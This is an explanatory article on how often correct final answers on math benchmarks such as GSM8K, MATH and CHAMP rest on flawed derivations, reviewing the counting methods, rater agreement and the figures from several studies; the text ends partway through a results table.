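# How often correct final answers rest on flawed derivations in math benchmarks

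## What a flawed derivation is and how its share is counted

A math benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a language model does mathematics. The model writes out a solution to each problem and ends with a final answer. A grading program extracts that answer and compares it with the benchmark's reference answer. If the two match, the model gets full credit, regardless of the steps before the answer. An *answer-correct solution* is one that passes this check. Some answer-correct solutions contain a false step or skip an essential one, and someone has to read the solutions to find out how many do, because the score depends only on final answers.

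### Grading by the final answer

Grading only the final answer is understandable, because checking a derivation takes a competent reader's time, while checking an answer automatically takes almost no effort. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH benchmark, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Each reference solution puts its final answer in a box. The grading program reads the model's boxed answer, adjusts for differences in format (0.5 and 1/2 count as the same) and tests for a match. Newer work does much the same. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper on how to draw text from a model, grades a 500-problem subset of MATH by telling the model to end with the words "The final answer is" and extracting what follows them.

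GSM8K's final answers are among the easiest to check, because every answer is a whole number and a plain string comparison is enough. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) commissioned the benchmark's roughly 8,500 grade-school word problems, which take two to eight steps of arithmetic, for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), set by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), began as a contest for strong high-school students. They have three hours to answer 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Under the rules that the MAA (2008) printed for that year's contest, the score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit, so nobody reads the students' working either.

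Two benchmarks go up to olympiad level. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from olympiads and from material for the Chinese college entrance exam. Its scoring program subtracts the model's expression from the reference expression and checks whether the difference is zero. About a fifth of the problems require a proof, and He and colleagues left these out of the automatic scoring because they knew of no accurate way to grade them. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,428 competition problems with difficulty ratings on a ten-point scale. Its answers come in too many formats for fixed rules, so the language model GPT-4o compares them with the reference answers. GPT-4o receives the whole solution, including the derivation, but is instructed to judge only whether the solution is consistent with the reference answer.

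*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions, with an emphasis on mathematics. Experts in over a hundred subjects wrote them to be too hard for the leading models of 2024. 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact answer. Here too, a language model, o3-mini, checks the final answer.

The people who built these benchmarks knew that correct answers can rest on flawed reasoning. Cobbe et al. trained a second model to recognise good solutions, labelled its training examples by final answer alone, and warned that some solutions reached the correct answer "using flawed reasoning, leading to false positives". He et al. noticed made-up reasoning in some correct responses. Phan et al. encouraged question writers to alter a question, for instance by changing the number of answer choices, when a model answered it correctly for bad reasons.

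### Three kinds of flaw

The smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x is 4, at x = 2. A sound proof is that (x − 2)² is never negative, and dividing it by x gives x + 4/x − 4 ≥ 0. A flawed derivation can also end in 4.

An *invalid step* states something false or does not follow from what precedes it. For example, a model asked for the minimum of x + 4/x for positive x might write: "The product of x and 4/x is 4. The sum of two positive numbers is never smaller than their product. So the sum is at least 4, and x = 2 attains it." The second sentence is false, since 3 + 3 is smaller than 3 × 3, but it happens to lead to the right answer here. For x + 9/x, the same rule gives a minimum of 9, but the true minimum is 6.

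An *unjustified step* may be true but lacks the argument it needs: "At x = 1 the sum is 5, at x = 2 it is 4, and at x = 4 it is 5 again. So the smallest value is 4." Every statement is correct, but the solution gives no reason why an untested value, such as 1.9, could not produce a smaller sum.

An *invented step* relies on a fact, condition or result that the model made up, which researchers call a hallucination, as in this derivation: "The problem says that x is a whole number. For x = 1, 2 and 3 the sum is 5, 4 and 4⅓, and from x = 4 upwards x alone is at least 4. So the smallest value is 4." The check covers every whole-number case, but the problem does not restrict x to whole numbers.

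The kinds of flaw overlap, since an invented condition is also a false statement about the problem. Studies disagree about which kinds to count, especially whether a missing justification is an error. Outright guessing is common. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a study with human annotations of olympiad solutions, logical fallacies and guesses make up most of the flaws in solutions with faulty reasoning.

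All of these are flaws in the written text, and they do not show what the model computed internally. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. A model could therefore compute 4 by a sound method and explain it badly. It could also reproduce the answer from its training data and write a flawless derivation for it.

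### The formula

*Answer accuracy* is the fraction of problems on which the final answer is correct. *Solution accuracy* is the fraction on which the final answer is correct and the derivation has no flaw. The *flawed share* is the fraction of answer-correct solutions in which a reader finds at least one flaw:

flawed share = (answer accuracy − solution accuracy) / answer accuracy

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 80 final answers right, and readers find a flaw in 20 of those 80 solutions. Answer accuracy is 80% and solution accuracy is 60%. The flawed share is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. Papers call this share the false positive rate, trace error rate or process error rate, among other names.

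Some papers divide by all solutions instead of the answer-correct ones, which in this example gives 20%. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 solutions to HLE physics questions. Of these, 154 had the correct final answer, and 24 of the 154 contained an error in the reasoning. Those 24 are 15.6% of the answer-correct solutions, which is the flawed share, but only 10.1% of all solutions. The gap widens as answer accuracy falls. If a model gets 20 out of 100 answers right and half of those have flawed derivations, the flawed share is 50% but the all-solutions figure is 10%. Dividing the all-solutions figure by the answer accuracy gives the flawed share.

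The formula also assumes that the reference answers are correct, which is not always true. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A wrong reference answer excludes sound solutions from the answer-correct group and can let unsound ones in.

### How an annotation study runs

To count flawed solutions, annotators read each solution one step at a time. The studies follow roughly the same procedure, but the details differ.

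Researchers first generate solutions and draw a sample. Uesato and colleagues took 200 answer-correct solutions from each model. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drew on twelve models and took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Because half the answers in such a sample are wrong by design, the flawed share is meaningful only as a percentage of the answer-correct solutions, not of all solutions.

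Researchers next split each solution into steps. Paragraph breaks don't reliably mark these steps, because one model starts a new paragraph after every equation and another puts a whole argument into one. Yeadon and colleagues asked the models to number their own steps. Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. That model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

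The annotators then need instructions and usually a test. Even for grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidates. To pass, a candidate had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an exam, but these annotators still hesitated over olympiad problems whenever they were unsure how to solve them. The researchers therefore gave them the *reference solution*, the worked solution supplied with the benchmark, as Uesato and colleagues had also done. Having it speeds up the reading, but it plausibly also tempts annotators to skim a derivation that is heading for the right answer. Zheng and colleagues explicitly told their annotators to verify every step. Annotation and review took more than 500 hours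 for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step-by-step labels on frontier-level problems.

In most of these studies, the annotator marks only the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong. Zheng and colleagues explain that it is unclear whether the steps after an error should count as correct. If a step finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the later algebra may be valid but still use a false value. In long solutions, models often try an approach and drop it. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a dropped approach as an error, but they do count a false claim made while trying it. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), three annotators instead score the whole derivation from 0 to 10, mostly by how many of the expected steps it covers. This score gives more information about quality, but someone must pick a cut-off before it can be used to calculate the share of flawed derivations.

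Finally, the share depends on how a study handles disagreement between annotators. Zheng and colleagues started with three annotators per solution and added up to two more until three gave the same label. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached three matching labels. If those solutions were flawed more often than the rest, the published share is too low. Uesato and colleagues averaged two raters and also gave a range, from the flaws that both raters marked to the flaws that either one marked. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, language models labelled all of them, and the lead author resolved the conflicts without seeing which side had proposed which label. That author's rulings decided the label for 16 of the 24 solutions counted as flawed despite a correct answer, so the result depends heavily on one person's judgment.

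### Agreement beyond chance

A count of flawed derivations is more trustworthy if a second reader would reach the same count. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Calculating the flawed share requires only the first of these judgments.

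Raw agreement flatters the raters when flaws are rare, though. Two people who each call 90% of solutions sound, without reading any, will agree on most of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

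On answer-correct solutions, the raters in Uesato and colleagues' study agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole derivation was sound, but kappa was only 0.34. Solving the formula for pₑ gives a chance agreement of about 80%, so the raters achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over chance. If both raters flag solutions at the same rate, these figures imply that each flags about 11 in 100. They disagree on 13, so both flag the same four or five, and at least one flags 17 or 18. The flawed share is therefore under 5% if both raters must flag a solution, or more than 17% if one flag is enough.

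The same study reported a kappa of 0.915 on its training data, where raters identified the first wrong step in solutions to problems that the model tended to get wrong. That figure is slightly too high because the researchers had already used the same data to remove the least consistent raters. But the contrast is real, and Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a solution with a wrong final answer usually contains a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw that leaves the answer correct can be subtle.

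## DeepMind's 2022 annotation of grade-school solutions

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) found that large language models solve many more word problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. As a side check on whether the models' own reasoning was sound, they read 50 random GSM8K solutions with correct final answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and counted the flawed derivations by hand.

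The main text of Wei and colleagues' paper reports that two of the 50 solutions (4%) reached the right answer by coincidence. An appendix gives the number as one, as does the main text of the paper's first version, from January 2022. The appendix also lists five solutions with minor imperfections, and a table caption there counts seven imperfect solutions in all. That total fits two coincidental answers rather than one, so two is probably the revised count and the "one" in the appendix a leftover from the first version.

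One of the coincidences occurs in a problem about 36 penguins sunbathing in the snow. A third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that 12 penguins swim and 12 go into the cave, then gave 12 as the answer without subtracting anything from 36. The answer is right only because the remaining penguins are also a third of the group. If a quarter of the 36 had gone into the cave, the same procedure would have given 9, but the correct answer would have been 15.

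The five milder cases are harder to classify. In one, LaMDA added a true but irrelevant sentence about someone's age. The other four contain false statements. One has the equation 60 − 1/3 = 40, which should subtract a third of 60. Another, about pies, says the guests ate 14 pieces and left 26, when they actually took 26 and left 14. Wei and colleagues reasonably judged that the logic was still understandable, but a stricter reader would call all four flawed, which would raise the flawed share of the 50 solutions from 4% to 12%.

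Fifty solutions are too few to estimate the share precisely. With two flawed out of 50, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The sample was also easy, since it came from the 14.3% of GSM8K problems that LaMDA answered correctly. Wei and colleagues thought coincidences were rare because GSM8K asks for a number, which is hard to get right by chance. They considered coincidences much more likely on multiple-choice and yes/no questions.

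### Design of the DeepMind study

Later the same year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made flawed derivations a main subject of their work. They compared training a model on word problems with outcome-based feedback, which depends only on the final answer, and with process-based feedback, which depends on the reasoning steps. They were interested in errors that can't be caught by checking the final answer. In a program for teaching children, it is easy to discard every solution with a wrong final answer, but much harder to discard one that reaches the right answer through false steps.

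The ten systems DeepMind annotated were all based on a single language model with 70 billion parameters. For each system, two annotators labelled each of 200 solutions that reached the correct final answer to a GSM8K test problem. The annotators could see the reference solution to each problem.

The annotators looked for the first "major mistake" in each solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that must be undone to reach the correct solution. This definition covers invalid and invented steps, but a true statement with no supporting argument may not count. Read literally, it would find no major mistake in the penguin solution, because every sentence there is true and none needs undoing. The four solutions with false statements that Wei and colleagues accepted would each contain one. The two groups' GSM8K counts therefore use different definitions of an error and cover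 different models.

Uesato and colleagues do not describe settling the disagreements behind the shares of flawed solutions, and report only the average and the range. They did review the disputed labels themselves for a separate set of 162 solutions, which they used to check their reward models.

### The systems and their flawed shares

Each system generated 96 solutions per problem and then picked one. The systems differ in how the researchers trained the model and in how the system made its pick:

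- Few-shot prompting: the prompt contains five worked examples, with no further training.
- Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.
- Final-answer training: the model generates many solutions, the researchers keep those with the correct final answer and train the model on them, and the cycle repeats.
- Outcome reward model: a second model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will end in the correct answer.
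- Process reward model: a second model learns from annotators' labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.
- Reward-model training: this works like final-answer training, except that the model learns from the solutions or steps that a reward model scores highest.
- Majority voting: the system takes the most common final answer among the 96 solutions and picks a random solution that ends in it.
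- Reranking: the system weights the 96 solutions by their reward-model scores, takes the final answer with the largest total weight, and picks the best-scored solution that ends in it.

The table gives the results from Uesato and colleagues, with their final-answer error rates turned into answer accuracies.

| System | Answer accuracy | Flawed share (average rater) | Both raters object | At least one rater objects |
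|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer training, majority voting | 76.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Fine-tuning + final-answer training, majority voting | 79.8% | 12.1% | 4.6% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning, majority voting | 77.7% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Few-shot + final-answer training, outcome reranking | 83.4% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuning + final-answer training, outcome reranking | 85.8% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
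| Fine-tuning, outcome reranking | 85.2% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Fine-tuning, process reranking | 85.9% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Few-shot + outcome-reward training, outcome reranking | 86.2% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuning + outcome-reward training, outcome reranking | 87.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning + process-reward training, process reranking | 87.1% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

With majority voting, few-shot prompting plus final-answer training reaches 76.5% answer accuracy and supervised fine-tuning reaches 77.7%, so a benchmark that grades only final answers would rate them nearly equal. But 19.8% of the correct answers from final-answer training rest on flawed derivations, compared with 11.4% from fine-tuning. Both the answer and the derivation are therefore correct on about 61% of problems with final-answer training and 69% with fine-tuning.

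Reranking with the outcome reward model cut the fine-tuned model's share of correct answers with flawed derivations from 11.4% to 4.4%. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, and only the method of choosing among its 96 attempts changed. This share therefore depends on the selection method as well as the model.

An outcome reward model helps a surprising amount, given that it is never trained on labels for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer to check it. They warn that this may be specific to math problems of this kind, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

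Sound derivations may also make a system's confidence more useful. When the researchers let the fine-tuned model with process reranking decline the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores, its rate of wrong answers fell roughly fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The rate fell only threefold for few-shot prompting plus final-answer training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when errors in the steps and the answer occur together, but they did not test this explanation.

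Each system's 200 solutions come from problems it answered correctly. Stronger systems answer more of the hard problems correctly, so their samples are probably harder, and the table may slightly understate the real improvement.

### Where the 14% baseline comes from

Uesato and colleagues report in the abstract that they reduced reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% is for PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, under few-shot prompting. This system is not among the ten in the table, and its figure is given without a range. Uesato and colleagues credit the figure to two earlier papers, the one by Wei and colleagues and another that introduced majority voting.

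The figure for PaLM's answer accuracy comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which reports 74.4% on GSM8K with majority voting over 40 solutions. Its main text gives no count of flawed derivations. Wei and colleagues do give one, with 7 imperfect solutions out of 50 (14%).

That is probably the origin of the baseline. If so, the baseline describes LaMDA, not PaLM, and includes five solutions whose logic Wei and colleagues accepted. Counting only the solutions they judged correct by coincidence would lower it to 4%, leaving almost no improvement in the later figure of 3.4%. A strict reader could still defend a baseline close to 14%, because four of the milder cases contain false statements. Either figure is a poor comparison, because Wei and colleagues sorted 50 LaMDA solutions themselves, while hired annotators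 used a different standard to sort 200 solutions from another model. Comparisons among the ten systems don't have this problem, since those systems share a base model and an annotation procedure.

### What the annotators flagged

For the example in the main text, Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose a bad solution from the few-shot model with final-answer training. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times whenever he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days.

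The model's first step multiplies 3 by 2 and correctly gets 6 masks a day. The next step states that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, the reference answer. This step is invalid because a day does not contain two days, but someone who checked only the equations would find no error. Uesato and colleagues point out that final-answer training rewards only the number at the end, so the sentences before it need not make sense to a human reader.

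An appendix shows five more flagged solutions from the few-shot model with final-answer training, this time drawn at random. They are a mixed lot.

In a problem about a bakery, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, a total of 65, which is 55 short of the goal. The model wrongly adds the sales up to 55 and subtracts that from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracts again, so the second mistake cancels the first and the final answer of 55 is correct.

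In another problem, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet of rowing. The model writes 0.2 litres for every ten feet instead of every foot, then misplaces a decimal point and gets 1.6 litres as the amount in the boat when it reaches the shore. The final answer on the next line is 16, which is correct but contradicts the derivation. In a problem about a classroom with 30 boys, the model writes several times that there are 3 boys, then uses 30 in the final sum.

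The other two solutions are much better. One calculates the change from a $10 bill for 60 cookies at ten cents each, and the only visible fault in the flagged step is a long string of decimals in place of 0.1 in the calculator expression. The other adds up the sea creatures that two people caught at the beach. An annotator marked it wrong because of an empty line before the final answer, but Uesato and colleagues say they would consider it correct.

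At least one of the five flags was mistaken by the researchers' own judgment, and the flag on the cookie solution looks mistaken too. Five solutions are too few to correct the 19.8% figure, but they show that the problems labeled "flawed" range from nonsense to formatting.

### How far the raters agreed

The raters' kappa of 0.34 corrects for a chance agreement of about 80%. Two raters who each flag one solution in nine at random would both call a solution sound with probability 8/9 × 8/9 and both call it flawed with probability 1/9 × 1/9, so they would agree with probability 65/81.

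On the training data, where the raters had to locate the first error, raw agreement was 92% (kappa 0.915), only five percentage points higher than on the answer-correct solutions. Kappa is much higher on the training data because two people choosing among many steps rarely pick the same one by chance. Chance agreement there, calculated from the published figures, is only about 6%. The raters disagreed less often on the training data even though naming the exact step is harder than saying yes or no, which fits the researchers' view that flaws behind a correct answer are harder to see.

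The ranges also allow a rough kappa for each system. The raters disagreed on the solutions that make up the gap between the last two columns of the table, and the flawed share is the rate at which the average rater objected. For fine-tuning with majority voting, this gives a kappa of about 0.35. For few-shot prompting plus final-answer training with outcome reranking, it gives about 0.05. (These are approximations: pooling all ten systems in this way gives about 0.24, somewhat below the published 0.34.)

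For the best system, kappa is about zero. Each rater flagged around 7 of the 200 solutions, and they flagged none in common. Two people who each picked 7 of the 200 at random would usually have no overlap either. The 3.4% may consist of subtle flaws that one careful reader catches and another misses, or of annotators' slips, like the objection to the empty line, and the labels are not enough to tell which. Four more systems have a lower bound of 0.5% or 0.6%, about one solution each.

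The true rate of flawed derivations could be higher than the upper end of a range, because both raters can miss the same flaw, especially when they can see the reference solution.

### Which comparisons hold up

The ends of each range come from two different rules for handling disagreement between raters, so systems should be compared under the same rule. With majority voting, few-shot prompting plus final-answer training has a larger share of flawed derivations than fine-tuning under both rules, even though the ranges overlap. The shares are 7.9% against 4.8% if both raters must object, and 31.7% against 18.0% if one objection is enough. The ranges are not confidence intervals and leave out sampling error. With 200 solutions per system, the gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain.

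Reranking also helps the fine-tuned model under both rules, lowering its share from 4.8% to 0.6% by the strict count and from 18.0% to 8.3% by the loose one.

Another result that Uesato and colleagues stress is less secure. When they replaced final-answer training with outcome-reward training, starting from few-shot prompting and using outcome reranking in both cases, the flawed share dropped from 12.4% to 5.5%. But if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters object, the share is 2.1% for final-answer training and 2.6% for outcome-reward training. All of the improvement is in solutions that the two raters disagreed about. It could still be real, since muddled writing plausibly draws more objections from single raters, but it depends on treating one rater's objection as evidence of a flaw.

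Five systems have flawed shares between 3.4% and 4.4%, a spread of two solutions in 200, which is too small to rank them. This also applies to process and outcome reward models, whose comparison was part of the study's purpose. On the fine-tuned model, the flawed share is 3.5% when reranking with the process model and 4.4% with the outcome model.

The figures also come from 2022 models far weaker than today's, so they don't estimate the flawed share for current models. The best system needed 96 attempts per problem and a reward model to get 87.3% of grade-school problems right. With majority voting, its underlying model incorrectly answered nearly two thirds of MATH's pre-algebra problems without diagrams. Zheng and colleagues later found a flawed share of 3.5% on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, close to DeepMind's 3.4%, but the annotation methods differed. They discarded solutions on which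 their annotators could not agree, whereas every flaw in DeepMind's 3.4% rests on a single rater's objection.

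## First counts on competition problems, 2022 to 2024

Competition problems require longer derivations than grade-school problems and usually a trick, but a model that misses the trick can still guess the answer. The first counts of flawed solutions to these problems came from reading small samples of output from models that are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Minerva on MATH, level by level

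*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a family of Google models built by training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The 62-billion-parameter version answered 27.6% of MATH problems correctly with one attempt each.

Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions to 100 random MATH problems, 20 from each of the five difficulty levels, to see how many correct answers rested on bad reasoning. They took one solution per problem at zero temperature, so the model always chose the most likely next piece of text. They counted a solution with a correct final answer as flawed if its reasoning was incorrect or incomplete, which included unjustified steps.

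In the table, the flawed shares are theirs. The last two columns are a reconstruction that assumes 20 answer-correct solutions at each level.

| MATH level | Flawed share | Flawed solutions out of 20 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| 3 | under 5% | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 4 | 15% | 3 | 3% to 38% |
| 5 | 30% | 6 | 12% to 54% |

The assumption of 20 correct answers per level fits the published shares, which are all multiples of 5% or below 5%. But Minerva, with 27.6% accuracy overall, could hardly have solved 20 out of 20 randomly chosen level 5 problems. The researchers probably drew the 100 problems from those it had answered correctly. If they didn't, the denominators were smaller and the shares are even less certain. For example, three flawed solutions out of ten would also give 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%.

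Even with 20 solutions per level, the intervals are very wide. The true share at level 5 could be anywhere from one in eight to more than half, and the drop from level 2 to level 3 is a difference of only two solutions. When levels are combined on the same assumption, 2 of the 60 solutions at levels 1 to 3 were flawed, compared with 9 of the 40 at levels 4 and 5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The share of flawed solutions therefore very likely rose with difficulty, but the sample is too small to show how steeply.

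Lewkowycz and colleagues put the flawed share for MATH as a whole at 8%. This is a weighted average:

average = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅f₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

Here f is the flawed share at a level and w is the rate of correct answers there. If a model answers 60% of level 1 problems and 10% of level 5 problems correctly, level 1 gets six times the weight of level 5. The weights correct for the sample having equal numbers from each level, while most of Minerva's correct answers on the full benchmark come from the easier levels. Without weights, and with "under 5%" counted as zero, the average would be 11%.

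The 8% therefore depends on which problems Minerva could solve and how sound its reasoning was. A stronger model with the same five shares would have a higher average.

### A single correct answer in 256 attempts

Lewkowycz and colleagues also had the 62-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 256 times. Majority voting over these attempts gave an answer accuracy of 43.4%. The model reached 84.5% on pass@256, a more generous measure that credits a problem if any of the 256 attempts ends in the correct answer. Some of the difference is luck, though some may reflect ability that majority voting doesn't show.

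Suppose one in 500 wrong derivations happens to end in the right number. If a model solves a problem soundly half the time, these accidents make up about 0.2% of its correct answers. If it solves a problem soundly only once in 500 attempts, accidents are about as common as sound solutions, so about half of its correct answers are flawed. If it cannot solve a problem at all, it has about a 40% chance of reaching the right number by accident at least once in 256 attempts, which pass@256 counts as a success. A correct answer that appears only once in 256 attempts is therefore suspect, because the model rarely, if ever, solves that problem properly.

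About 2,000 problems passed at pass@256 but failed under majority voting, and 270 of those had exactly one correct answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read 25 of these lone solutions and sorted them as follows:

- 11 were correct.
- 4 had correct reasoning but skipped explanations that a proper grader would want.
- 4 had the right approach with a minor mistake.
- 4 used a wrong method.
- 2 needed a diagram that the model had only as drawing code, and reached the answer by false reasoning.

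Minerva used one of the wrong methods on a problem that asks how many integers from 25 to 250 are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 integers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), which leaves 222. Minerva instead cubed 25 and 250, getting 15,625 and 15,625,000. It gave the base-10 logarithms of these results as 4 and 7, and concluded that there are 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 perfect cubes between them. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got 222. The logarithms don't determine the number of cubes, and there are 226 cubes from 25³ to 250³.

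Lewkowycz and colleagues put the flawed share in this group at roughly 30%, which doesn't quite match their categories. The last three, which they label as false positives, add up to 10 of 25, or 40%. Leaving out the minor mistakes gives 24%. Adding the solutions with skipped explanations to the 10 gives 56%, and their definition of a flaw as incorrect *or incomplete* reasoning suggests including them.

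At least one of the four solutions in the skipped-explanation group is also plainly wrong. The problem asks for the product of sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) and sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva added and subtracted the numbers inside the arcsines, as if arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 were arcsin 0.9, and got 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two factors are actually about 0.80 and 0.11, but their product is exactly 0.09 because of the identity sin(x + y) sin(x − y) = sin²x − sin²y. A reader who knows the answer and the identity could easily take this for a correct solution with a few lines missing.

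Lewkowycz and colleagues used the 30% figure to estimate how much of the 84.5% would remain if answers with flawed derivations were excluded. Majority voting accounts for about 43 points. They reduced these by 8%, the flawed share in the single-attempt sample, and reduced the other 41 points by 30%. That leaves about 68%, or about 64% if the flawed share in the second group is 40%. They considered their estimate a lower bound because they had deliberately looked where flaws should be most common, and because about 90% of the solved problems had more than one correct answer.

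### A higher count on the same benchmark

The flawed share of correct answers on MATH was much higher than 8% for other models. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, had people check solutions with correct answers from two 13-billion-parameter math models, one solution per problem. They found flaws in 29.2% of Abel's solutions and 28.3% of WizardMath's. Both models were weaker than Minerva, with answer accuracies of 15.2% and 10.9%, which may explain part of the difference. Differences in the readers' standards could also explain some of it.

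Xia and colleagues also trained a language model to score each step and used it to estimate the flawed share for ten models. The estimates fell from about 40% for the weakest model to around 20%, then stopped falling as answer accuracy rose further. Two versions of WizardMath had answer accuracies of 18.7% and 31.0% but nearly identical estimated shares, 16.5% and 16.7%. For the two models that people had checked, the estimates came within three percentage points of the human counts. However, Xia and colleagues had used those same counts to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

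### CHAMP and the first wrong step

In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) used 270 harder problems from Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies*, a classic training book for high-school competitions: 80 in number theory, 40 in combinatorics, and 50 each on polynomials, sequences and inequalities. For each problem they wrote a full solution and listed the relevant concepts (general facts, such as the formula for a difference of squares) and hints (tricks for that problem).

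Many of the book's problems ask for a proof, so Mao and colleagues rewrote them where possible to have a final answer. One original problem asks for a proof that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for an integer n greater than 1. The new version asks how many integers n from 1 to 99 make the expression prime, and the answer is 1. A model that tries n = 1, 2 and 3 gets 5, 32 and 145, of which only 5 is prime, and can guess that no larger n gives a prime. It can then get full credit without proving this, which is the hard part of the original problem.

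Mao and colleagues assigned each problem at random to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or Google's PaLM 2 Medium, so each model got 67 or 68 problems. Each model solved its problems twice, once from the problem statement alone and once with the concepts and hints added. The three researchers annotated all 540 solutions themselves because the work required expertise. In each flawed solution they marked the *first wrong step*, meaning the first objective mistake, such as an arithmetic error or a misreading of the question. A strategy that merely looked unpromising did not count. They do not describe a second person labeling the same solutions, so the rate of agreement between annotators is unknown.

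Two of their published examples have correct answers and flawed derivations. In the first, GPT-3.5 had to find the smallest value of x²/y² + y²/z² + z²/x² − (y/x + z/y + x/z) for positive x, y and z. It correctly showed that the sum of squares and the sum in brackets are each at least 3, then subtracted one bound from the other and got 0, the correct answer. But the difference between two lower bounds isn't always a lower bound on the difference. For example, x + 1/x and x² + 1/x² are both at least 2 for positive x, but at x = 2 the first minus the second is −1.75. A valid proof sets a = x/y, b = y/z and c = z/x, and uses the inequality a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca.

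In the second example, GPT-4 had to find the smallest value of |36ᵐ − 5ⁿ| for positive integers m and n. It tried five pairs, found 11 at m = 1 and n = 2, and stopped because the other values were larger. Its arithmetic is correct, but checking five pairs doesn't rule out a smaller difference. A proof could start from the last digits. Since 36ᵐ ends in 6 and 5ⁿ ends in 5, the difference ends in 1 or 9, so only 1 and 9 would have to be ruled out as smaller values. Mao and colleagues marked the solution as incorrect, so in practice their "objective mistakes" include generalising from a few cases.

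### Answer accuracy against solution accuracy

PaLM 2 Medium had the most extreme result. It wrote one fully correct solution in 136 attempts (two prompts for each of 68 problems), although Mao and colleagues report its answer accuracy as 14.7%. That is 10 correct answers if the figure covers one prompt, or 20 if it covers both. At most one of those answers had a sound derivation, so at least 90% of them rested on flawed reasoning.

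The GPT models did better. The table combines answer accuracies on all 270 problems with the number of annotated solutions that had no errors. Because Mao and colleagues assigned the models at random, the four models' average accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the share of annotated solutions with correct answers.

| | Problem only | With concepts and hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer accuracy | 28.5% | 33.0% |
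| GPT-4, answer accuracy | 41.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answer accuracy | 58.1% | 65.9% |
| PaLM 2 Medium, answer accuracy | 14.1% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among the 270 annotated solutions (estimate) | 96 | 113 |
| Annotated solutions without an error | 32 | 64 |
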